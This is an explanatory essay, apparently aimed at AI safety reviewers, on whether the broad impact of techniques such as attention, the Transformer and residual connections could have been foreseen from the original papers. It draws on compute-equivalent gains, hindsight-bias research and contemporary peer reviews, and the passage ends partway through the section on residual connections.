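# Predicting which narrow AI techniques will become general capability multipliers

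## What makes a technique general, and what counts as foreseeing it

Many machine learning papers propose a technique for a single task, such as translating sentences, labelling photographs or solving school mathematics problems. A few of these techniques later improve almost every kind of AI system, including systems for tasks their inventors never had in mind. Six well-known cases are attention, residual connections, batch normalization, diffusion, learning from human preferences and group relative policy optimization. People who review AI research for safety have to judge a paper before its consequences exist, so it matters to them how much of this wider use an attentive reader could have foreseen when each paper appeared.

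### Networks, training and compute

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. The calculation runs in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using its own parameters, and passes on a new list. A picture or a sentence goes in as numbers, and an answer comes out, such as a label or a guess at the next word.

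To train a network, a program runs it on examples and computes the loss, a number that is higher when the answers are worse. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, more than 800,000 times as much.

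Loss falls fairly regularly as models and datasets grow. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is a floor that no model gets below and the other two terms shrink as parameters (N) and data (D) increase. This regularity lets us measure techniques in units of compute.

### The size of a gain and its breadth

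As a working definition, a general capability multiplier is a technique that, with little change, reduces the resources needed to reach a given performance on many unrelated tasks. Techniques can vary in how large the reduction is and in how many unrelated tasks it applies to. "With little change" excludes ideas that people have to reinvent for each new field. Deciding which tasks are unrelated takes some judgement, but two translation tests should count as one task, and translation and image recognition should count as two.

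A technique that greatly improves performance on one task can be less general than one that gives smaller gains on many. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as various add-on techniques. Letting a model look up text similar to what it was predicting was equivalent to more than a 43-fold increase in compute on one next-word-prediction dataset, but less on others. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to more than a 9-fold increase on many tests. Under the working definition, the step-by-step prompt is the better candidate, although its largest reported gain is smaller. Davidson and colleagues warn that a technique equivalent to five times the compute on one test may not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because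 extra compute tends to improve nearly everything.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues convert benchmark gains into compute, because ten percentage points on a mathematics test are not the same amount of progress as ten on a general-knowledge test. The procedure is to train one model without the technique and another with it, using compute C for each, and measure how much better the second does. They then estimate the compute C′ that the plain method would have needed to do equally well. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

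*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extends this number to a function, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with compute C/f(C). For example, if the old method takes 1,000 units and the new one takes 250, the gain is f(1,000) = 1,000/250 = 4.

The gain may not stay at 4 as budgets grow. For example, hypothetical technique A has a gain of 4 at every scale, while hypothetical technique B has a gain of f(C) = 2√(C/1,000), which rises with compute C.

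| Compute with the old method | Compute with A | Compute with B | Gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 158 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 500 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 20 |
| 10,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 50,000 | 200 |

At 100 units, B is worse than the method it is meant to replace. At 1,000 units it helps, but only half as much as A. Above 4,000 units B is better than A, and its lead keeps growing. A research group that compared them only at 1,000 units would wrongly pick A.

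The difference comes from how steeply loss falls as compute increases. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor is a·C^(−p) for the old method and b·C^(−q) for the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q). If p equals q, the exponent of C is zero and the gain is constant. If q is larger than p, loss falls faster under the new method and the gain grows with compute. For Technique B, q is twice p.

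Gundlach and colleagues found examples of both kinds. The gain from using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of the older LSTM network rose from 7.9 to 29 over the range of their experiments. The gain from a bundle of later refinements to the Transformer stayed nearly constant. The researchers also raise the possibility that some algorithms do harm at small scale and help at large scale, as B does.

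However, extrapolating such a curve is risky. Gundlach and colleagues projected that the combined gain over the LSTM would be a factor of 3,360 at 2023 training budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gave estimates from 485 to 35,860, even when the curve was constrained to match a loss they had measured.

The measure has other weaknesses. Gains do not simply multiply. Separate tests of four refinements suggested a combined gain of 3.55, but using them together gave 1.33. The result also depends on the old method used for comparison, since a technique can look much better against a ten-year-old baseline than against last year's.

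A more awkward problem for some of the six cases is that f(C) is undefined where the old method cannot reach the target at all. If training breaks down in a very deep network, no amount of extra compute will match a technique that prevents the breakdown. A similar problem arises in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which found that, in small models, changes to the model between 2019 and 2025 were worth a factor of 3.7, against 12.0 for better data. The paper cautions against treating the model changes as unimportant, since much of their value lay in making larger amounts of compute usable. Gains measured on small models leave out most of that value.

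### Why breadth matters to a safety review

A reviewer assessing a paper on image labelling will naturally ask what better image labelling could do. If the same technique also makes language models and code generators cheaper to train, the review has covered only a small part of the paper's effects, and probably the less important part. The authors cannot fill this gap by describing how they intend to use the technique, because the systems that matter may belong to other people or not exist yet.

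The consequences also reach people with smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain times the training compute, so a fourfold gain makes 1,000 units of compute equivalent to 4,000. Epoch AI adds that other laboratories soon catch up if an innovation is easy to copy, and that novices may later be able to afford a dangerous capability that once only a leading laboratory could. Adding the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. Because later techniques can strengthen a finished model in ways its developer did not anticipate, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one currently thought hazardous.

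Whether a technique's gain grows with scale has some bearing on policy. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that if most important gains do grow with scale, a cap on the size of training runs would work better than people had estimated, because it would keep those gains small too. It also predicts that attempts to hold back algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well, because a technique like B becomes harder to overlook once budgets are large enough that even a clumsy implementation beats the old method.

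### Stated, inferable and hidden generality

"Could it have been foreseen?" is too loose a question to settle from documents, so it helps to separate three grades.

Generality was *stated* if the authors wrote in the original paper that the technique should work beyond the tasks they had tested. A sentence that names another field and gives a reason the technique should work there is better evidence of foresight than a closing remark that the approach "may be useful elsewhere", which takes no effort to add.

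Generality was *inferable* if a careful reader could have concluded it from the published mechanism and results, whether or not the authors did. Peer reviews, where they survive, are evidence of this because they record what informed readers thought before anyone knew the outcome. Uptake in the first year or two is also evidence, because it shows whether other groups applied the technique to new tasks. Uptake is noisier, since researchers try many things without much conviction and pay more attention to papers from famous laboratories.

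A technique's generality was *hidden* if it became visible only after a later change in scale, hardware or companion techniques. The lack of any mention in the early record is not enough to establish this, because readers may have failed to look. There should also be an identifiable change that made the generality visible.

What a reviewer can infer about a technique's generality depends partly on which experiments the researchers chose to run. A paper that tested Technique B only at 100 units would report a failure, and the technique's generality would be hidden. Tests at 100, 200 and 400 units would show gains of 0.63, 0.89 and 1.26, and a reviewer could see the upward trend even though the first two results were worse than the old method. Gundlach and colleagues therefore urge researchers to test how their improvements change with scale.

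Later recollections count for less than any of these records, including the recollections of the inventors. The reason is hindsight bias.

### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge that an outcome was more likely after learning that it happened. The founding experiments appeared in a 1975 paper, reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more, while four other groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

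Students without the extra sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, compared with 57.2% among those who believed it had happened. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 such comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average, and roughly doubled its odds. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the ending, they still overestimated what they would have known.

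Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 for relevance on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who believed the Gurkas had won. Anyone rereading a famous machine-learning paper also knows the outcome. A sentence about other applications looks like a clear signal, and the reader has no similar sentences from forgotten papers to compare it with.

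The evidence for hindsight bias is broad, though some replications have failed. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. A 1977 experiment is closer to the present subject because its participants judged the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, reproduced the effect in both of its classic designs. The direction of the bias seems safe to rely on, but its exact size seems less so.

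People's memories of what they expected are especially unreliable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants recalled their earlier expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they had been. The same people rated the outcome as less foreseeable afterwards, so one part of hindsight bias can occur without another. The memory result matters most for the history of a technique, because an interview given ten years later relies on that kind of recall.

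Suppose a reader would have given a technique a 10% chance of becoming general when it was published. If hindsight doubles the odds, that becomes 18%, and if it raises them by a factor of 3.5, the largest shift in Fischhoff's data, it becomes 28%. These figures are only a rough guide, because students judging a colonial war are a poor model of experts judging a paper. Still, the error could be large enough to make an unlikely success look like something a reviewer should have caught.

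Careful use of contemporary records reduces this problem but not selection on the outcome, which arises because all six cases are successes. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, argues that looking only at successes yields half the information needed, and gives an example from political science. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, noticed that their governments all repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. The two did go together among East Asian countries. When Geddes added slow-growing countries from across the developing world, the relationship disappeared, because slow growers repressed labour just as often.

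Suppose that 5 of 1,000 papers introduce techniques that become general capability multipliers, and that all 5 contain a prediction of wide use, as do 200 of the other 995. A reviewer who relied on that prediction would pick out 205 papers and be right about 5 of them, or one in 41. A historian who read only the 5 successes would see none of the false positives and could mistake the prediction for a perfect sign. The real proportions depend on how rare multipliers are, which can't be determined from successes alone.

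A fair comparison also needs ordinary proposals, including those that hardly anyone remembers. Using only well-known papers that disappointed would bias it, since they are well known partly because they looked promising or came from prominent groups. Geddes describes a similar problem in comparing countries: choosing them by region had the same effect as choosing them by growth, because East Asia grew unusually fast.

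We can still use the six cases to estimate roughly how often a sign was present among successes. Even if all six had it, the true share among multipliers could be as low as about 61%, because at that rate six randomly chosen multipliers would all have the sign one time in twenty. These six are also famous cases, not a random sample. They are better suited to testing sweeping claims. For example, one well-documented case of hidden generality would refute the claim that careful reading at publication is always enough to foresee it.

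## Attention: from aligning words in translation to the Transformer

Attention entered machine translation in 2014 as an addition to an existing kind of network. In 2017, a group based mostly at Google built the Transformer, a network that dropped the older design and relied on attention instead. Readers of the 2014 paper had much less evidence than readers of the 2017 paper, so the two papers need separate grades.

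### One vector for a whole sentence

A translation network in 2014 typically had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. Both were usually recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, with each word. The LSTM from the previous section is a type of RNN designed to keep information for longer.

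The encoder turned every sentence, whether five words or fifty, into a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this bottleneck was why translations got worse as sentences got longer. One of their examples is an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients, based on "his status as a health care worker at a hospital". A network of the older kind translated the first half correctly, then wrote that the right depended on the doctor's state of health.

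### Scores, weights and a weighted sum

Their solution was to keep one vector, called an annotation, for every source word. One RNN reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and joining their hidden states gives an annotation that describes a word together with its surroundings. Before each new word of the translation, the decoder computes a fresh mixture of the annotations:

1. A small neural network, a, takes the decoder's latest state s_(i−1) and the annotation h_j of source word j, and produces a score, e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j).
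2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).
3. The decoder multiplies each annotation by its weight and adds the results: c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j.

The decoder then chooses word i of the translation using the mixture c_i, its own state and the word it has just written.

Suppose the source is "the black cat", the French translation so far is "le", and the next word should be "chat" (cat). Real annotations contain many hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two for each annotation.

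| Source word | Annotation | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 |
| black | (0, 2) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 |
| cat | (3, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 |

The weighted sum is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1) = (2.57, 1.07), which is close to the annotation for "cat". When the decoder reaches the next word, "noir" (black), its state has changed, and so have the scores. If "black" scores 3 and "cat" scores 1, the weighted sum becomes (0.38, 1.80), which is close to the annotation for "black". The decoder can therefore handle the different word orders of English and French without any rule about adjectives.

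Training doesn't require labels showing which words correspond, because every step is a smooth calculation and the ordinary training procedure can adjust the scoring network along with everything else. Mixing source words also has an advantage over picking just one when a word's translation depends on its neighbor. In French, "the" in "the man" becomes "l'" because the next word is "homme", and a mixture can include information from both English words.

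### The 2014 results

Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks on 348 million words of parallel English and French text and tested them on 3,003 new sentences. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one.

| Longest training sentences | BLEU without attention | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
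| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

Extra training time does not explain the difference. The two networks in the bottom row trained for 108 and 111 hours on the same model of graphics processor (GPU), and the one with attention made fewer than half as many parameter updates. The network with attention trained on the shorter sentences also beat the older network trained on the longer ones.

However, the best attention network scored 28.45 after longer training, while Moses, an established system that translated phrase by phrase using statistics, scored 33.30. Attention was slightly ahead only on sentences without rare words, by 36.15 to 35.63. A sceptical reader in 2014 could fairly have called attention a large improvement to a method that was still behind.

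### What a reader could have expected in 2014

Bahdanau and colleagues made modest forecasts. They hoped for better machine translation and a better understanding of natural languages, and they identified an obstacle to wider use, which is that the decoder has to score every source word for every word it writes. A 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation requires 900 scores, while a 10,000-word document with a translation of the same length requires 100 million. They thought this computation was acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but wrote that it "may limit the applicability of the proposed scheme to other tasks".

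The mechanism is less tied to translation than these forecasts suggest. The annotations in its three steps could describe regions of a photograph or short stretches of a sound recording instead of words. The paper also cites a 2013 network, built by Alex Graves, that turned typed text into handwriting, using weights to match each pen movement to the characters it was drawing. Graves's weights could only move forward through the text, which suits handwriting but not translation between languages with different word orders. The 2014 scoring network removed that restriction. A reader could therefore have found evidence from two quite different tasks that the mechanism was not specific to translation, and a reason to expect the newer version to apply more widely than the older one.

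Bahdanau later traced the idea to translation exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between two texts. He gave this account in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024. It deserves limited weight because he was recalling events from years earlier, but it fits the paper's narrow aims.

By the end of 2015, researchers had published attention networks that captioned photographs and transcribed speech. Cho and Bengio co-wrote early papers on both, so the uptake was not fully independent. Still, it shows that people who understood the mechanism could see uses for it outside translation within about a year.

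### Replacing the recurrent network

By 2017 attention was a common component of language systems, but it was nearly always used alongside an RNN. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the RNN. Their main complaint was that it was slow. An RNN cannot start on word 20 until it has finished word 19, so it makes poor use of a GPU, which is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once.

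The distance between words was another problem for RNNs. In *Transformer*, a blog post by one of the inventors, Uszkoreit (2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". An RNN has to carry "bank" through several steps before it reaches "river" and can determine which kind of bank is meant. The Transformer compares the two words directly.

The Transformer uses self-attention, which updates each word's vector with information from the other words in the same sentence. Three learned matrices turn each word's vector into three new vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "bank" in a sentence that also contains "river", the network computes the dot product of the query of "bank" with the key of every word, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these dot products into weights, and the new vector for "bank"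 starts from the weighted sum of all the values. If training has given "river" a key that matches the query of "bank", the value of "river" will make up a large share of that sum.

With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the dimension of each key vector. The formula closely follows the 2014 procedure, in which the decoder's state served as the query and each annotation as both key and value, but it replaces the small scoring network with a dot product. Vaswani and colleagues say the two scoring methods need about the same amount of computation in theory, but dot products are much faster in practice because they can use highly optimised matrix multiplication code.

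Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. The Transformer used keys of length 64, so without the division, typical scores would differ by about √64 = 8. Softmax would then give one word about e^8, or 3,000, times the weight of another, and training could barely adjust the attention weights. Dividing the scores by 8 reduces the typical ratio to about 2.7.

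Each layer runs eight such calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that different "heads" can pick up different relations between words. Because a weighted sum ignores word order, the model adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Residual connections and layer normalization, which later sections discuss, surround both the attention step and this network.

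During training the correct translation is available, so the network can predict all its words at once. A mask sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight and stops the network from copying the answer. The trained network still has to write the translation of a new sentence one word at a time.

### Path lengths and costs

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with the alternatives in a table that is probably their paper's best evidence of its wider usefulness. In the table, n is the length of the sequence and d is the length of each word's vector. A convolutional layer combines each position with its neighbours in a window of width k, and restricted self-attention uses only r neighbours. The entries give growth rates without constant factors.

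| Type of layer | Operations per layer | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolutional | k · n · d² | constant | log_k(n) |
| Restricted self-attention | r · n · d | constant | n/r |

Shorter paths make it easier for networks to learn connections between distant positions, because the signal passes through fewer steps. Self-attention has the shortest possible path and processes all positions at once, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. For a 30-word sentence and vectors of 512 numbers, it needs roughly 0.5 million operations per layer, against 7.9 million for the recurrent layer. For a text of 5,000 words, it needs about ten times as many operations as the recurrent layer. This is a new form of the obstacle from 2014,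 and the proposed remedy was the restricted version in the bottom row.

These advantages extend beyond language to any data that can be arranged as a sequence of vectors, provided that distant parts affect one another and the sequence is not too long. Given the field's past, it was also plausible that faster training would lead to wide use. According to Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models*, in 2003 Bengio and colleagues published a neural network for predicting the next word, but simple word-counting methods remained standard for about a decade, partly because the networks took weeks to train.

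### The 2017 results

The researchers trained a base model in 12 hours and a big one in three and a half days, each on one machine with eight GPUs. They estimated the compute from the training time and the speed of the chips. The table compares both models with the strongest earlier single model and the strongest earlier ensemble, a group of models that translate together.

| System | FLOP for English–German | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU |
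|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 2.0 × 10^19 | 26.03 | 40.56 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 7.7 × 10^19 | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 × 10^18 | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, big | 2.3 × 10^19 | 28.4 | 41.0 |

On German, the base Transformer beat the best single model with a sixth of the compute and the best ensemble with about a twenty-third. Both ratios understate the compute-equivalent gain at this scale, since the Transformer also scored higher. On French, however, the base model did worse than every listed rival, and the big Transformer beat the single models but not the best ensemble.

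Vaswani and colleagues also tested the Transformer on constituency parsing, in which a program divides a sentence into nested phrases. With about 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a four-layer Transformer scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 for an earlier RNN that also treated parsing as a kind of translation. The best specialised parser trained on the same data scored 91.7. Adding 17 million automatically parsed sentences raised the Transformer's score to 92.7. RNNs of this kind had struggled with training sets as small as the first one. The result is good evidence that the design could move between language tasks without much redesign, but it provides no evidence about pictures or sound.

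### What the inventors expected

The 2017 paper does state wider generality in its conclusion, which sets out plans to extend the Transformer to inputs and outputs other than text, and to study restricted attention for large ones "such as images, audio and video". These plans are specific enough to be meaningful, since they name other kinds of data, the obstacle of their size and a possible remedy. Papers sometimes change after they first appear, so a dated statement is also useful. On August 31, 2017, about three months before the conference, Uszkoreit wrote that the team had already started applying the Transformer to images and video.

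*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, June 2017), written by seven of the eight Transformer authors, described an early experiment. They trained a single network on eight tasks, including image labelling, captioning, speech recognition, parsing and translation. The network was mostly convolutional, with some attention layers. In an ablation, they removed the attention and retrained the network.

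| Task | Accuracy with attention | Accuracy without attention |
|---|---|---|
| English–French translation, per token | 76% | 72% |
| Labelling photographs (ImageNet) | 67% | 67% |

Kaiser and colleagues describe attention as slightly helpful on ImageNet, but the rounded results they report are the same with and without it. They stress that attention did not hurt performance on a task it wasn't designed for.

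An ablation measures what a component adds to a particular system, and this one removed attention from a network whose convolutions already moved information around the picture. Attention had little left to do there, so removing it could not show how well a network would perform if attention took over the job of the convolutions. The experiment therefore did not justify the obvious conclusion that attention was a language technique that image models could do without.

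### What the reviewers wrote

The conference, then called NIPS, published three reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017). Reviewer 1, who had spent a lot of time reimplementing the model, was enthusiastic and reported that many other people were trying to replicate it. The reviewer predicted "significant impact on the field of NLP [natural language processing] almost instantly", but found none of the underlying techniques "strikingly novel" and saw the achievement as combining them and getting the details right.

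Reviewer 2 praised the new design and the complexity table, but wanted a formal definition of the multi-head calculation and tests of statistical significance. This reviewer also asked for results on long sentences, where the advantage should be greatest if the argument about short paths is right. Reviewer 3 wrote a short paragraph, mostly about clarity and useful implementation hints.

None of the three reviewers mentioned images, sound or any other use outside language. That is weak evidence about what they believed, because they were deciding whether to accept the paper, and a correct prediction about photographs would not have changed the decision. It is better evidence that three competent reviewers can approve a general technique without writing down how general it might be.

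The reviewers may also have seen weaker results than later readers did. The abstract in the proceedings record of *Attention is All you Need* gives 27.5 BLEU for German, an improvement of just over one point, while the published paper gives 28.4. Reviewer 2 mentions an improvement of "about 1 BLEU point", which matches the lower figure. At least one reviewer, Reviewer 1, also knew about the result on a second language task, parsing.

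Reviewer 1's remark on novelty matters for anyone trying to spot such papers early. "Attention Is All You Need" contained few new components. Attention was three years old, and other researchers had already used self-attention for reading comprehension and summarisation. The paper's new claim was that a network could do without recurrence and convolution altogether, which a reader who checks only what a paper adds can miss.

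### Beyond language

The inventors acted on their plans within months. In February 2018 several of them published the Image Transformer, which generated small pictures. Later that year Google researchers used a Transformer to compose piano music.

The larger change in image recognition came only in October 2020, when another Google team published the Vision Transformer. It cuts a picture into square patches, treats them like the words of a sentence, and uses almost no machinery designed for images. After training only on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million pictures, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. But after initial training on as many as 300 million pictures, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. In November 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international contest in predicting protein structures, using a network in which attention relates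 positions along the protein chain.

In 2024, Ho and colleagues described Transformers as widely adopted in vision. Translation, image recognition and protein structure prediction have little in common, so attention easily meets the breadth requirement for a general capability multiplier. The remaining questions are how large the gain was and whether anyone could have known its size in 2017.

### A gain that grows with compute

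As described in the previous section, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rose from 7.9 to 29 within their experiments. They trained both designs from scratch at many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs, all tiny by current standards. Both learned to predict the next token in the same collection of web text. Because a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) can make a good design look poor, the researchers tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a separate learning-rate rule for each design.

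They then plotted the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, C, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9, and fitted a curve to the remainder. The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and as C^(−0.093) for a modern Transformer. By the formula from the previous section, the gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The gain of 7.9 applies where the remaining loss is 3.4, and the gain of 29 where it is 2.5.

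Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77. No one trained an LSTM that large for the comparison, so this figure depends on the curves staying straight. It also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM. They say they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and that a more thorough search for good settings could narrow the gap. But the experiments may also have understated the Transformer's benefit, because all the training texts were only 128 tokens long. Ho and colleagues point out that Transformers may have a greater advantage on texts of more than 1,000 tokens.

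On speech data, Droppo and Elibol (2021), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, also found that loss fell faster with scale for Transformers than for LSTMs.

Ho and colleagues instead collected published results for 103 Transformers and 127 other language models, and fitted a formula in which using a Transformer lowers the reducible loss by a constant percentage. The best estimate was 4.6%, equivalent to a compute gain of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. This is much lower than 77, but the formula gives Transformers and other models the same exponents, so the estimated gain can hardly grow with compute. It rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25.

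People often cite a larger number for the same paper. Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The closest figure in Ho and colleagues is 61, which they quote from Hernandez and Brown (2020). It is the ratio of the compute a 2014 translation network needed to the compute a 2017 Transformer needed for the same English–French score, so it includes all the improvements from those three years, including attention itself.

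| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, measured | Small modern Transformers and small LSTMs | 7.9 to 29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | The same designs at 2017 budgets | about 77 |
| Ho and colleagues, statistical fit | Published Transformers and other language models | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) |
| Hernandez and Brown | A 2017 Transformer and a 2014 translation network | 61 |

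All four estimates of the gain are well above 1. The controlled experiments seem the most informative about how the gain grows with scale, since they vary the design while keeping the text and the test the same. I would not give much weight to the agreement between 61 and 77, because they measure different things.

### Could a reviewer in 2017 have measured the slope?

Computing cost did not prevent the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, a chip released in 2017. The Transformer team trained one big model in three and a half days on eight slightly older GPUs. A laboratory with the computing power to produce the Transformer paper could also have run the comparison, as could a well-funded reviewer.

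The published results would not have been enough to show whether the Transformer's advantage grew with model size. Vaswani and colleagues did vary the size of their model, and BLEU on their development set rose from 23.7 with two layers to 26.4 for the big version. But a reviewer would also have needed to know how much a well-tuned rival improved with size, and the paper compares each rival only at the one size its developers had chosen.

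The effect would apparently have shown up with the components of 2017. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a version without four later refinements. Those refinements had a combined gain of only 1.33, as the previous section reported, so the version without them still had a gain of about 6 over the LSTM. Its loss fell as C^(−0.089), still much faster than the LSTM's.

Getting a trustworthy answer would have been hard, because a reviewer could easily have underestimated either the LSTM or the Transformer. Standard practice in 2017 included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorising the data. In a check on one small LSTM, the recommended settings from a leading 2017 paper gave a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout, so a reviewer who followed the usual advice would have underestimated the LSTM. Conversely, Reviewer 1 found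 that the simple training method that worked well for LSTMs seemed to fail on the Transformer. Someone who only swapped one network for the other in existing code might have wrongly concluded that the Transformer didn't work.

The ideas needed to interpret the slope were also only just appearing. Hestness and colleagues showed in December 2017 that loss falls predictably with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues list that work among several studies that found little difference in exponents between designs. A reviewer relying on it would have expected a constant gain and might not have looked for a growing one. So someone could in principle have measured the slope at a modest price, but they would have had to ask an unusual question and tune patiently. Even then, a slope measured on text would not have shown whether the technique would work on photographs or proteins.

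### Grades for 2014 and 2017

For 2014, I grade attention's wide use as a component as inferable. "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" did not claim wide generality and gave a reason to doubt it. But the mechanism worked on any set of vectors, a similar one already worked on handwriting, and researchers soon used attention for captioning and speech. I grade its use as the basis of an entire network as hidden. That use depended on residual connections and layer normalization, neither of which had appeared in 2014, and on hardware suited to parallel calculation, so I don't think a reader of the 2014 paper should have predicted the Transformer.

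The grade for 2017 is "stated", because "Attention Is All You Need" named images, audio and video as future uses, and its authors were working on some of them within months. Broad use within language was also inferable from the paper's parsing test and table of path lengths. The size of the benefit outside language was hidden, at least for images, where the Vision Transformer overtook convolutional networks only when trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contained. A safety reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have flagged the paper as relevant to many kinds of AI, but would have had little basis for saying how much it would matter.

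The central formula is still in use. The modern Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues use as their reference in 2026 still computes queries, keys and values, although it has only a decoder and differs from the original in how it marks positions, normalises its layers and processes each word between attention steps. Leading companies reveal little about their newest designs, but open-weight models, whose structure anyone can inspect, continue to use attention. Some of those released since 2025 apply full attention in only a fraction of their layers and use less demanding substitutes in the rest, because the computation needed to score every pair of positions is still a problem for long texts.

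## Residual connections: from image recognition to almost every deep network

Each step of a Transformer uses a residual connection, which adds the step's input back to its output. Four Microsoft researchers introduced residual connections in December 2015 to train much deeper networks for image recognition. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), they tested the technique only on images but predicted that it would work elsewhere too.

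### Deeper networks that did worse

By 2015 the best image networks had 16 to 30 layers, and extra depth had brought large gains in accuracy. Past a certain point, though, more layers made the results worse. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, a plain 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the training pictures. So the cause wasn't overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. Kaiming He and colleagues called this loss of accuracy in deeper networks the degradation problem.

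In principle, a 34-layer network should be able to match the training error of an 18-layer one. If we add 16 layers that each pass on their input unchanged to a trained 18-layer network, the resulting network gives exactly the same answers and so has the same training error. Settings at least as good as the shallow network's must therefore exist, but training failed to find them, even when it ran three times as long.

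The remedy changes what the layers have to learn. Suppose a group of two or three layers should turn an input x into H(x). In a residual network the group computes only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x, and a shortcut adds x back:

y = F(x) + x

If x is (3, 1) and the ideal output is (3.2, 0.9), the layers only have to produce (0.2, −0.1). If the ideal output is x itself, training can push the layers' parameters towards zero, which is easier than making several layers reproduce x exactly. The shortcut has no parameters and requires only one addition.

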